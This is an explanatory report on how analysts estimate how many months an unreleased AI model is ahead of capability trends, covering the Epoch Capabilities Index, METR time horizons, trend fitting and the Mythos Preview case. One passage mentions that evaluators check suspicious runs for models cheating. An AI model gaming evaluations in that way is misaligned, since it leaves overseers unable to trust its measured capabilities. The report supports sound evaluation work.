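# Estimating how many months ahead an unreleased AI model is from capability trend lines

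## What it means to call a model "months ahead"

In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability. Cyber capability here mostly means skill at turning known software weaknesses into working attacks. The group combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one score per model, plotted the scores against time, and compared Mythos Preview with the straight-line trend since early 2025. The model scored well above the line, and the line would take roughly seven months to reach that score.

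When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave access only to a small number of partners, for defensive security work. It still published a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities and risks. This was Anthropic's first system card for a model it was not making generally available. Mythos Preview was therefore an unreleased model, meaning one that exists and that somebody has scored, but that is not generally available. Some unreleased models never leave the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described one that appeared to be more powerful than the best Mythos model. Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding and for generating data, and the company had no plans to release it.

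Most models stay private for some time before release. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) notes that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before the public sees them. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* says that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 (the long first stage of training) about seven months before its release and kept its model o1 secret for ten months, though it adds that companies now tend to release models fairly soon after testing them. These figures are calendar months between two events. Epoch AI's estimate of seven months comes from comparing a model's score with a trend line, so it doesn't necessarily correspond to seven months of work at Anthropic.

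### Why outsiders want the number

Part of the demand for these estimates comes from risk assessment, where older tests have become less useful. Mythos Preview scored so near the top of many of Anthropic's most concrete tests that the company had to rely on looser evidence. In the system card, Anthropic described this evidence as staff impressions and a search for acceleration in the trend of scores, which it called "highly noisy and backward-looking". The trend mattered because one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is AI that compresses two years of progress into one. The company found that Mythos Preview's gains were above the earlier trend, attributed them to causes other than AI doing the research, and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. It also said it was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model.

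By August the tests had become even less informative. Anthropic said in its new risk report, quoted by Axios, that its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen private data, but it disclosed in the companion *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers mostly could not see it. People without that access have published scores and dates to work with, and a trend line is one of the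 few measures of speed they can build from those.

People who defend computer systems have a more practical reason: they want to know how long they have before attackers get similar capabilities. Delaney and Acharya suggested treating the time between a capability's first appearance inside a company and its public release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms could use the best models to find and patch holes. Anthropic's scheme for sharing Mythos Preview works much like this, and *Project Glasswing* describes it as giving defenders at companies such as Apple and Cisco "a head start". It is harder to say how long that head start will last. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported the restriction and expected similar capabilities to appear before long. The UK's AI Security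 Institute (AISI) also thought more such models were likely, and told organisations to see to the basics: security updates, access controls and logging.

A longer lead also gives rivals more reason to steal the internal model. Delaney and Acharya pointed out that a rival who wants to reach the front has to steal that model, because a model stolen after its release is already months old.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for slower gains in capability, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, followed it in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined legislation, including speed limits on AI improving itself. Part 2 also conceded a tension in Anthropic's position, since a leading company has more influence over the others but accelerates the whole field by being ahead. In a passage quoted in *Amodei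 Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model "very substantial", arguing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) expects six weeks to achieve less. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is nowhere near that long, so on this view the two countries would probably have to slow down together. Amodei and Lifland disagree about much, but both arguments depend on how many months of lead a leader can give up.

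### The vertical gap and the horizontal gap

A trend chart plots each model as a dot, with dates along the bottom and capability scores up the side. The frontier on a given date is the highest score any model has reached by then. A trend line is fitted to the dots that set the frontier, and its slope is the number of points it gains in a year.

Suppose the trend line is at 150 points on 1 June and rises one point a month. That day, a developer announces a model that scores 156. There are two ways to measure how far above the line the model is.

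Go straight down from the dot and you meet the line after 6 points. This vertical distance is the score gap. Go to the right instead, keeping level at 156, and you meet the line on 1 December, the day it finally reaches that height. This horizontal distance is the lead in months: the date at which the trend line reaches the model's score, minus the model's own date. The answer is six months. With a straight line there is no need to draw anything, since

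lead in months = 12 × score gap ÷ slope in points a year,

which gives 12 × 6 ÷ 12 = 6. A model below the line gets a negative number by the same sum, and people then call it "behind trend".

The stretch of line between June and December is still in the future on the day of the announcement, so nobody has scored a model there. The analyst has extended the line by assuming that the frontier will keep rising as it did before.

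Converting points into months is useful because points mean very little to most people. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges many benchmarks into a single score for each model, and Epoch AI warns that a score is meaningless except in comparison with other models' scores. Most people can't judge whether a 6-point lead is large, but they can picture a lead of six months. The conversion requires the slope of the trend line, which Epoch AI put at 14 ECI points a year for frontier models since September 2024.

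Epoch AI has measured the gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in both points and months. In the first part of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by 8 points on average, and by four months. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would be nearly seven months rather than four. Presumably the four months came from looking up when closed models had reached similar scores. Scores rise in jumps as models are released, so the date when models actually reached a score can differ by months from the date on a smooth trend line.

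### Ahead of what?

People call a model "ahead" of a trend, of the best public model, or of a particular rival, often without saying which. The invented model scores 156 when the trend line is at 150. Suppose that the best public model that day scores 153 and the best known model from one rival company scores 148. If the trend rises one point a month, the developer could accurately say in a press release that its new model is six months ahead of the trend, three months ahead of the best public model, or eight months ahead of the rival.

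Epoch AI, for example, put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend. On the same chart, it put OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which customers could already buy access to, two to three months ahead. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was therefore much shorter than seven months. For defenders, the comparison with public models is more useful than the comparison with the trend line, because attackers can already use public models.

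Comparisons with a rival are the hardest to define. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* relayed a report that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic in building a model of comparable power. That estimate describes a company's progress towards a product, which is different from a distance on a chart, even though both are measured in months. The rival may also have an unreleased model. If an outsider compares one company's private model with another's public one, some of the apparent lead may only reflect when each company chooses to release its models.

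### Four choices behind any figure

Estimating a model's lead in months requires choosing a score, a fitted line, a baseline and a date, but headlines often include only the resulting number.

A model's estimated lead can depend heavily on which score is used. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead on the combined cyber score, but Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* looked at a single benchmark, CyberGym, and found the model almost exactly on the trend line, with 83.1% against 81.8% for GPT-5.5. Point Estimate considered CyberGym a good test with room for higher scores. Epoch AI suspected that there was almost no room left, in which case strong models would get similar scores even if their abilities differed.

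A model's lead in time is its gap in points divided by the slope of the fitted line, so a steeper line gives a shorter lead. On the ECI, Epoch AI found a slope of 14 points a year for the period of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The slope was 6 points a year for models that do not reason in this way. A 6-point gap is about five months on the steeper line and a year on the shallower one.

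A reader who sees "ahead of trend" needs to know the baseline, which may be the whole industry's trend, the developer's own trend, or one earlier model. A company that is catching up can rise above its own trend while the industry's trend stays the same. In April, the writer Ramez Naam argued that Mythos Preview broke the trend of Anthropic's own models but showed no acceleration once other companies' models were included. On his reading, Claude models had gone from well below OpenAI's to narrowly ahead of them. TheZvi's *Claude Mythos #3* reported this analysis along with a challenge from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who doubted that the analysis was meaningful.

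A public model's date is usually easy to choose, but an unreleased model has several candidates. Anthropic gave its own staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the partners got theirs. The lead runs from the model's date to the date the trend line reaches the same score, so using the earlier date adds six weeks to the lead if the model's score stays the same. The score may well differ between versions, though. Epoch AI plotted an early version of Mythos Preview separately from the April one and found it very close to GPT-5.5, so the date and the score have to come from the same version. Model 2 has no release date and may never get one, so an analyst has to pick another day, perhaps the end of training or the day staff began to use it.

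## The scores that place models on one scale

A trend chart plots one score for each model, so the score has to work for both a model from 2023 and one announced last week. No single benchmark covers that range. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that strong models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. Two measures avoid this problem. The ECI combines dozens of benchmarks, and METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human.

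### Joining tests that few models share

The method behind the ECI comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which used 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It had 1,324 scores, slightly under a fifth of the 6,802 possible, because nobody runs every model on every benchmark.

Despite the gaps, two models that never took the same test can be compared through a model that took both of their tests. In an older table from Epoch AI, the small 2023 model Mistral 7B scores 54% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and GPT-5 scores 87% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. The two models have no test in common there, but GPT-4o mini has scores on both, 91% on GSM8K and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. The competition problems are therefore much harder than the school ones, and GPT-5 must be far above Mistral 7B. In the discussion under *Introducing the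 Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI confirmed that the index includes old, saturated benchmarks such as GSM8K and WinoGrande, which extend the record back to earlier models.

### One model, two benchmarks

To get from the grid to a score per model, the ECI uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The theory assigns each model one capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The benchmark's slope has nothing to do with the slope of a trend line; it describes how quickly scores on that test rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* connects the three numbers like this:

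expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−benchmark slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curve flattens near 100% for models far above that level and near 0% for models far below it.

A model at GPT-5's level has a capability of 150. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, so the model is 4.6 points above each. WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21.

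- WeirdML: 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.37, which gives an expected score of 59%.
- ARC-AGI: 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.97, which gives an expected score of 72%.

A steeper benchmark distinguishes more clearly between models of similar capability, but over a narrower range. The expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

Analysts know a model's scores and have to infer its capability from them. Suppose a new model gets 72% on ARC-AGI and 80% on WeirdML. The ARC-AGI result implies a capability of about 150, and the WeirdML result implies nearly 163. No single capability fits both scores, but if the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes are held fixed, the value with the smallest total squared error is about 152.5. This is much closer to the ARC-AGI figure because ARC-AGI's curve is steeper, so the error grows quickly as the estimate moves away from 150. The full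 calculation fits the capabilities of all the models together with the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes.

Epoch AI uses only benchmark scores, not release dates, and assumes nothing about how capability relates to time or computing power. This is useful for trend analysis because, if frontier scores rise steadily over time, that trend is not built into the method.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues concede is false. They chose it because it was the simplest version to try. It works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation, on average. Some of its errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. *A four axis Bayesian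 Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits capability into four scores. By its estimates, models have passed every group of humans on scientific knowledge and reasoning, while human experts still lead on fluid intelligence. A model can therefore be well ahead of the trend in coding and roughly on trend elsewhere, and a single ECI score will average the two.

### Anchors, refits and error bars

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding ten to every capability and every difficulty changes no expected score. Doubling them all also changes no expected score if you halve the benchmark slopes. Somebody therefore has to choose the scale's zero and the size of a point. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and on that scale GPT-5 scored 2.65. For the ECI, Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One ECI point is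 therefore a twentieth of the capability gap between those two models, which were released in June 2024 and August 2025.

Epoch AI refits the scale with each new batch of results, and warns that a model's score may shift slightly even if its own data have not changed. OpenAI's o3, for example, scores 144.3 at its high setting in the older table and 147.1 in a later Epoch AI list of frontier models, though part of that difference may come from how the two tables treat a model's settings. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, nearly three points equals more than two months of progress, so anyone estimating a lead should take all the scores from the same fit.

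In November 2026, Epoch AI changed its fitting method. Ho and colleagues had used least squares to find the single set of values that best fit the observed scores. To get error bars, they moved one model's capability away from its best value until the total error rose by 5%. That shows how sensitive the fit is, but it doesn't give the probability that the true value lies inside the bar. The new method, which Álvarez and Barry (2026) describe in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, produces thousands of plausible sets of values, each with a capability for every model. A model's ECI is now the average across those sets. Its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

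Álvarez and Barry also say that the new method lets them compare models directly. Each plausible set includes scores for both models, so they can count how often the first scores higher than the second. Comparing two separate intervals is cruder because it ignores that some of the uncertainty, such as uncertainty about a benchmark's difficulty, shifts both scores together.

Two details of the current method matter for very strong models. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, whereas before, any four scores were enough. The new method also can't handle a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI replaces a perfect score with 0.999. That value is fairly arbitrary, and Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that it affects the results. It could do so because, under the formula, a score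 of 99.9% on ARC-AGI taken alone implies a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% implies only 22. The full fit weighs such a score against all the others, which should soften the effect, but the newest models have the largest number of perfect scores.

The two anchor models have no error bars because Epoch AI fixed their values. Every other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

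### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic used its own variant of the index, the AECI, to assess Mythos Preview. *Epoch AI*, a note on the system card, explains that Anthropic copied Epoch AI's code and added its own benchmarks. The calculation used about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. The companion note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the link between Epoch AI's data and Anthropic's as sparse, because few models have results in both.

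An AECI value can't be read as an ECI value, even though the same formula produces both. The public and internal benchmarks are linked on one scale only by the models tested on both. If there are few such models, an odd result from one can stretch or shift the internal part of the scale, with little other data to correct it. The two indexes also give weight to different skills, because the hundreds of internal tests favour the skills Anthropic chose to test. A model that scores 160 on the AECI could score 155 or 165 on the ECI.

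A lead in months calculated within the AECI can still make sense if the score gap and the slope of the trend line both come from it. But outsiders don't have the internal scores, so they can't repeat the calculation or see how the result would change with different benchmarks. The same note lists this sensitivity to benchmark choice among the AECI's limitations, because several selections would be reasonable and some would make Mythos Preview look stronger than others would.

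### Measuring capability in human working time

METR bases its time horizon on how long tasks take people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them on tasks that a computer can mark. The version introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically made about four attempts at each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, it used an expert's estimate.

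AI models then attempt the same tasks, with six runs per task. They succeed less often as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here t is the human time for the task in minutes, p is the model's chance of success, and a and b are numbers that METR fits for each model. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p falls to one half. At that point the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = a ÷ b.

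Suppose a model has a = 7 and b = 1. Its 50% horizon is 2⁷ minutes, or about two hours. It succeeds 73% of the time on tasks half that long and 27% of the time on tasks twice that long. Its 80% horizon is about 49 minutes. Both horizons describe the same curve, so anyone comparing two models has to use the same success rate for both.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people take to do the tasks. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another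 third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Analysts usually plot the logarithm of the horizon, partly because horizons vary so widely. GPT-4's was about four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours in early 2026. On an ordinary axis, the early models would all lie flat along the bottom, whereas a logarithmic axis gives each doubling the same height. GPT-5 was about five doublings above GPT-4, and Opus 4.6 was a little over two above GPT-5. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals also rises in a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so analysts can use a straight trend line. METR tried linear and hyperbolic curves on models released up to March 2025 and found that exponential growth fitted much better than either. Analysts can then calculate a lead in months as they do on the ECI, using doublings instead of points.

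Capability scores and time horizons rank models in much the same way. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship between their scores and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models, then tested it on the rest. The scores accounted for 85% of the variation. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

### Why the newest model is the hardest to score

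The unreleased models that attract the most attention are those that appear more capable than any earlier model, and their scores are the least precise.

On ARC-AGI, the formula predicts a score of 99.8% for a model at 174 ECI points and 99.3% for one at 169. (Claude Fable 5.2 set the ECI record of 174 in November, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*.) More than four months of progress at the recent trend therefore changes the predicted score by only half a percentage point. WeirdML's shallower curve separates the two models more, with predicted scores of 91% and 87%, but a difference of four percentage points could still be noise.

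A score near a benchmark's ceiling gives a less precise estimate of a model's capability. Suppose that results typically miss the expected score by 10 percentage points in the middle of the benchmark's range, which is about the amount of noise Epoch AI's method assumes before it is fitted to the data. With ARC-AGI's slope, a single result near 50% then places a model within about 2 points either way on the capability scale. At 95% the margin is more than 4 points, and at 99% it is almost 10. The noise gets smaller near the ceiling, but the curve flattens faster. A commenter on *A benchmark is a sensor* pointed out that exam designers draw an "item information curve" for a question, which shows how precisely it measures people at each level of ability.

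Combining many benchmarks reduces the error only if enough of them are still hard. Near-perfect scores are good evidence that a model is not weak, but they don't show how strong it is. Most of the benchmarks in the AECI were below Mythos Preview's level, which made its score less certain. The same effect appears in the public index. On Epoch AI's frontier list, o3's 90% interval runs from 145.3 to 148.5. For Gemini 3 Pro, which came seven months later, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a score of 154.0 and an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which is about twice as wide and extends much further above the score than below it.

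New and harder benchmarks would help, but when nearly every model fails a benchmark, its difficulty can't be estimated precisely. Ho and colleagues thought their method somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The score of the first model to do well on such a benchmark depends heavily on this uncertain estimate, so it may change as more models catch up and the estimate improves.

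Time horizon measurements have had a similar shortage of long tasks. The tasks behind METR's original figures mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*. METR's January update, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), enlarged the set. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, but that was still few. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a METR researcher declined to take the twelve-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, more than three and a half doublings. Cotra added that the human times for long tasks were more often guesses. By May, when METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart, it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

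METR has since added much longer tasks. In its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were rising fast and becoming more difficult to measure. Measurement is difficult partly because long, realistic work is often hard to mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also set models tasks that require judgement. When it asked them to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff found none of the results useful. A model's position at the top of the scale may therefore depend on how many tasks of each kind the test contains.

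Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only flattering results, and guards against this by running models itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards. For an unreleased model, both require access from the developer. Developers sometimes grant it, and both Epoch AI and METR tested Mythos Preview before its release. But a METR evaluation involves about a thousand runs, people have to check suspicious ones for cheating, and the process typically takes at least one or two weeks. If a developer offers no access, or too little time, only its own scores are available.

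### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Critics of capability scores doubt that an ECI point represents the same difference in capability at both ends of the scale, because no natural unit of capability exists to check it against.

The size of a point depends on the choice of the logistic curve. On ARC-AGI, that curve makes a rise from 50% to 72% worth about 4.5 points, and a rise from 95% to 98% worth the same. This equality follows from the formula, not from evidence that the two rises are equal amounts of progress. Exam designers sometimes use another S-shaped curve, based on the normal distribution, which looks almost identical in the middle but would make the rise from 95% to 98% about 30% smaller than the rise from 50% to 72%. Both curves put the models in the same order, so the ranking is much more reliable than the distances between models.

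Benchmarks also change along with the models, because people design new ones to separate the models they expect to test. The method can only separate progress in models from changes in tests by assuming that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. If newer benchmarks behave differently from older ones, ECI could rise steadily even while progress in models speeds up or slows down.

Time horizons use a familiar unit, but equal multiples of time need not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data for 26 AI models, letting the relationship between the time a task takes humans and its difficulty bend where the data suggested it should. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The bend is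 far below the level of current models, but it shows that a doubling can represent different increases in difficulty on different parts of the chart. There are too few long tasks to rule out another bend near the top.

Epoch AI nonetheless describes the ECI as linear, so that in theory a 10-point jump should be equally "impressive" whether it starts at 100 or 140. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI. In its example, if the time horizon doubles with every 5 points, steady growth in ECI means exponential growth in the time horizon. Epoch AI defends using relative changes in slope as a sign that progress is getting faster or slower.

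Some evidence supports this reading. Frontier scores have risen in fairly straight lines for long periods, although the method doesn't use dates, and the scores track the logarithm of a measure that METR built separately. I would be cautious about treating the agreement with METR's measure as independent confirmation, since both measures use logistic curves and rely on tasks that a computer can mark.

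How much the objection matters depends on whether the model scores above the frontier. Stretching or squeezing the scale without reordering the models would not change the date on which the frontier first passed GPT-5's score, so a comparison between two levels that models have already reached does not depend on the units. A model above the frontier has no such date yet, so its estimated lead does depend on the units. For example, the invented model scored 156 when the trend line was at 150 and rising one point a month. If each point above 150 requires as much progress as 1.5 points below it, and progress continues at the old pace, the line will take nine months to reach 156 instead of six.

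## Fitting the trend line

Before analysts can extend a trend line, they have to fit it to past scores, usually by ordinary least squares. This method chooses the level and slope that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the data points and the line. Epoch AI fitted its current ECI trend this way to thirteen models. The line rises from 137.3 points on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, to about 162 on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, so its slope is about 14 points a year. Analysts can get quite different slopes from the same index, depending on which models they include and what shape they allow the line to take.

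### Which models to include

Epoch AI used only record-setters, meaning models that beat every earlier score when they came out. Including every release would mix frontier models with small, cheap ones. GPT-5 nano, for example, came out on the same day as GPT-5 and scored 141, while GPT-5 scored 150. The slope would then depend partly on how many small models companies released each year.

The record score rises in steps, because it stays level until another model beats it. Fable 5 scored 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and no model in Epoch AI's data had beaten it by 13 August. By then the trend line had risen to 164.5, so the frontier was two points below the trend, or nearly two months behind it. The line is fitted to the points where the record jumps, so it tends to run above the frontier between releases. A new model can therefore beat the best public model by several points and still be exactly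 on trend.

The steps also vary in size. OpenAI's o1 beat o1-mini by six points, while GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by only 0.3, and a least-squares fit gives each record equal weight. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares record-setters with three other ways of preparing the data:

- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records;
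- the best score so far on every single day, so that a long-standing record counts for more;
- a daily value that climbs gradually from one record to the next, so that more frequent releases do not look like faster progress.

Its main conclusions held for all four, which suggests the steps are not a serious problem for the long-run slope. They matter more in a short window with only a few records.

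Choosing records also favours lucky scores. Every score contains some error, and the highest of several noisy scores is more likely to be too high than too low. If luck inflates the records by about the same amount throughout, it raises the whole line without changing the slope. But the newest models have the widest error bars, so luck may raise the recent end of the line more and make it slightly too steep.

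An analyst can also fit a line to one developer's models. In Epoch AI's table, the scores of Claude models that set a new high for Anthropic between October 2024 and June 2026 rise by about 15 points a year, close to the industry's 14. But Anthropic's line ends nearly three points below the industry's, so a new Claude model would look further ahead of Anthropic's trend than of the industry's.

The analyst should fit the line without the model being judged. Suppose a developer had announced an unreleased model on 13 August 2026 with a score of 171.5, seven points above Epoch AI's line. At 14 points a year, it would be six months ahead. If the analyst adds it to the other thirteen models and fits the line again, the slope rises to 15.6 points a year and the gap shrinks to 5.3 points. The model is now only four months ahead, because including it moves the line closer to it. A newly announced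 model is always at the end of the line, where a point has much more influence on the slope than one near the middle.

### Which date to use

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, dates each model by the day its developer first announced it publicly, which outsiders can check. People inside a company could instead use the end of training or the first day that staff used the model. Making every model's date earlier by the same number of months would shift the trend line to the left without changing its slope.

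But the delay between training and release varies. Suppose the frontier rises 28 points over two years of release dates, or 14 points a year. If the first model finished training seven months before its release and the last only one month before, the training dates span two and a half years, and the slope falls to about 11 points a year.

The worst option is to mix the two kinds of date. If an analyst dates an unreleased model by the end of its training and compares it with a line built from release dates, the model will look ahead simply because it is unreleased. Most models on the line would also have looked ahead of trend if someone had scored them privately a few months before release.

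### How far back to go, and whether the line may bend

A shorter window is more relevant to the present because it excludes older models that companies built differently, but it leaves fewer models to fit. Starting the fit to Epoch AI's table with GPT-5 in August 2025 instead of o1-mini in September 2024 raises the slope from 14 to nearly 17 points a year, but that fit uses only eight models.

Analysts can also keep the old data and let the line change slope at a breakpoint. Epoch AI did this with scores from December 2021 to December 2025, a period with 17 record-setters. For each of 5,000 possible break dates, it fitted two straight segments that met at that date, and it chose the date with the smallest total squared error, 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it, a slope ratio (later slope divided by earlier) of 1.85.

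A two-segment line will almost always fit better than a single straight line because it has more parameters to adjust. Epoch AI therefore compared the two using AIC and BIC, standard measures that penalise a curve for each extra parameter. The two-segment line scored better on both. It also scored better in 90% of 2,000 randomly resampled versions of the data on AIC, and in about 80% on BIC. This is fairly good evidence that the slope changed, but the timing and size of the change are much less certain. The 90% interval for the slope ratio ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the breakpoint ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

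One of the dates in the data may also be wrong. The table behind this analysis lists only one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated 24 May 2024 and scoring 132.3 points, which made it a record-setter just after the supposed break. Epoch AI's later table separates a May version with 127.2 points from a September version with 132.7, so the high score probably belongs to the September version. Correcting the date would tend to push the break later, towards the first reasoning models.

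For its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI sorted the models into reasoning and non-reasoning groups and fitted a separate line to the record-setters in each. It did not search for a break in the trend.

| | Breakpoint analysis | Reasoning split |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setters | 17, from December 2021 to November 2025 | 10 non-reasoning, from March 2023; 13 reasoning, to June 2026 |
| Where the slope changes | At the best-fitting date, April 2024 | Between types of model |
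| May the line jump? | No, the segments must meet | Yes |
| Earlier slope | About 8 points a year | About 6 points a year |
| Later slope | About 15 points a year | About 14 points a year |

The earlier slopes differ at least partly because the analyses cover different periods. The breakpoint analysis included models from before 2023, when the record rose from 104 to 119 in just over three months. Those early scores have very wide error bars, and Epoch AI said leaving them out would not substantially change its conclusions. The second analysis started with GPT-4, so it excluded that rise.

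The later slopes are closer, but the two methods account for the rise differently. On 12 September 2024, the non-reasoning line stood at 132.6 and the reasoning line at 137.3. The split models this 4.7-point gap as a one-off jump. Two segments that have to meet can't jump, so they can only fit the same rise with a steeper slope. An analyst who extends that slope assumes, in effect, that part of the one-off gain will repeat every year.

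An analyst can also set the break around an event of interest. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was roughly twice as fast as its progress from March 2024 until then.

### Testing for acceleration

A curve can fit old data well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI's April 2026 report tested curves on data that had not been used to fit them. It used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a combination of several maths benchmarks, and results from WeirdML V2. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems that also feeds into the ECI.

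Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The simplest was a straight line. Two allowed a change of slope, either at a breakpoint or between non-reasoning and reasoning models. The remaining five accelerated smoothly, ranging from a line with a slight upward bend to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. None of the smooth curves could bend downwards, so the test was better suited to finding acceleration than a gradual slowdown.

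Epoch AI compared the curves by repeatedly fitting them to earlier data and measuring how far their predictions missed later results. For the ECI, it started with models released up to June 2024, then added one model at a time and refitted every curve until it reached the end of the data. The main criterion was the prediction error over the six months after each fit. Epoch AI also repeated the comparison with some observations removed, and counted another curve as equally good if it beat the best one in at least 5% of these trials.

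On three of the four measures, there was strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models performed best overall, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning ones. But some of the smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI said it could not determine a precise growth rate.

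WeirdML V2 was the exception, with a single straight line fitting best and no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggested that this might be because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a real break.

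I find the first explanation plausible because the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and maths, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results. Epoch AI warned that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. An ECI trend line may therefore be too steep for judging a model's lead in such work.

Testing on later data also can't remove all hindsight. Epoch AI knew in 2026 that reasoning models mattered and chose its categories accordingly. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reasoning models to fit a second line to.

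### How fast time horizons double

Kwa and colleagues published the best-known trend line in March 2025. They found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days). They noted that progress might have been faster since 2024, but had little confidence in this because only seven frontier models were released in that period.

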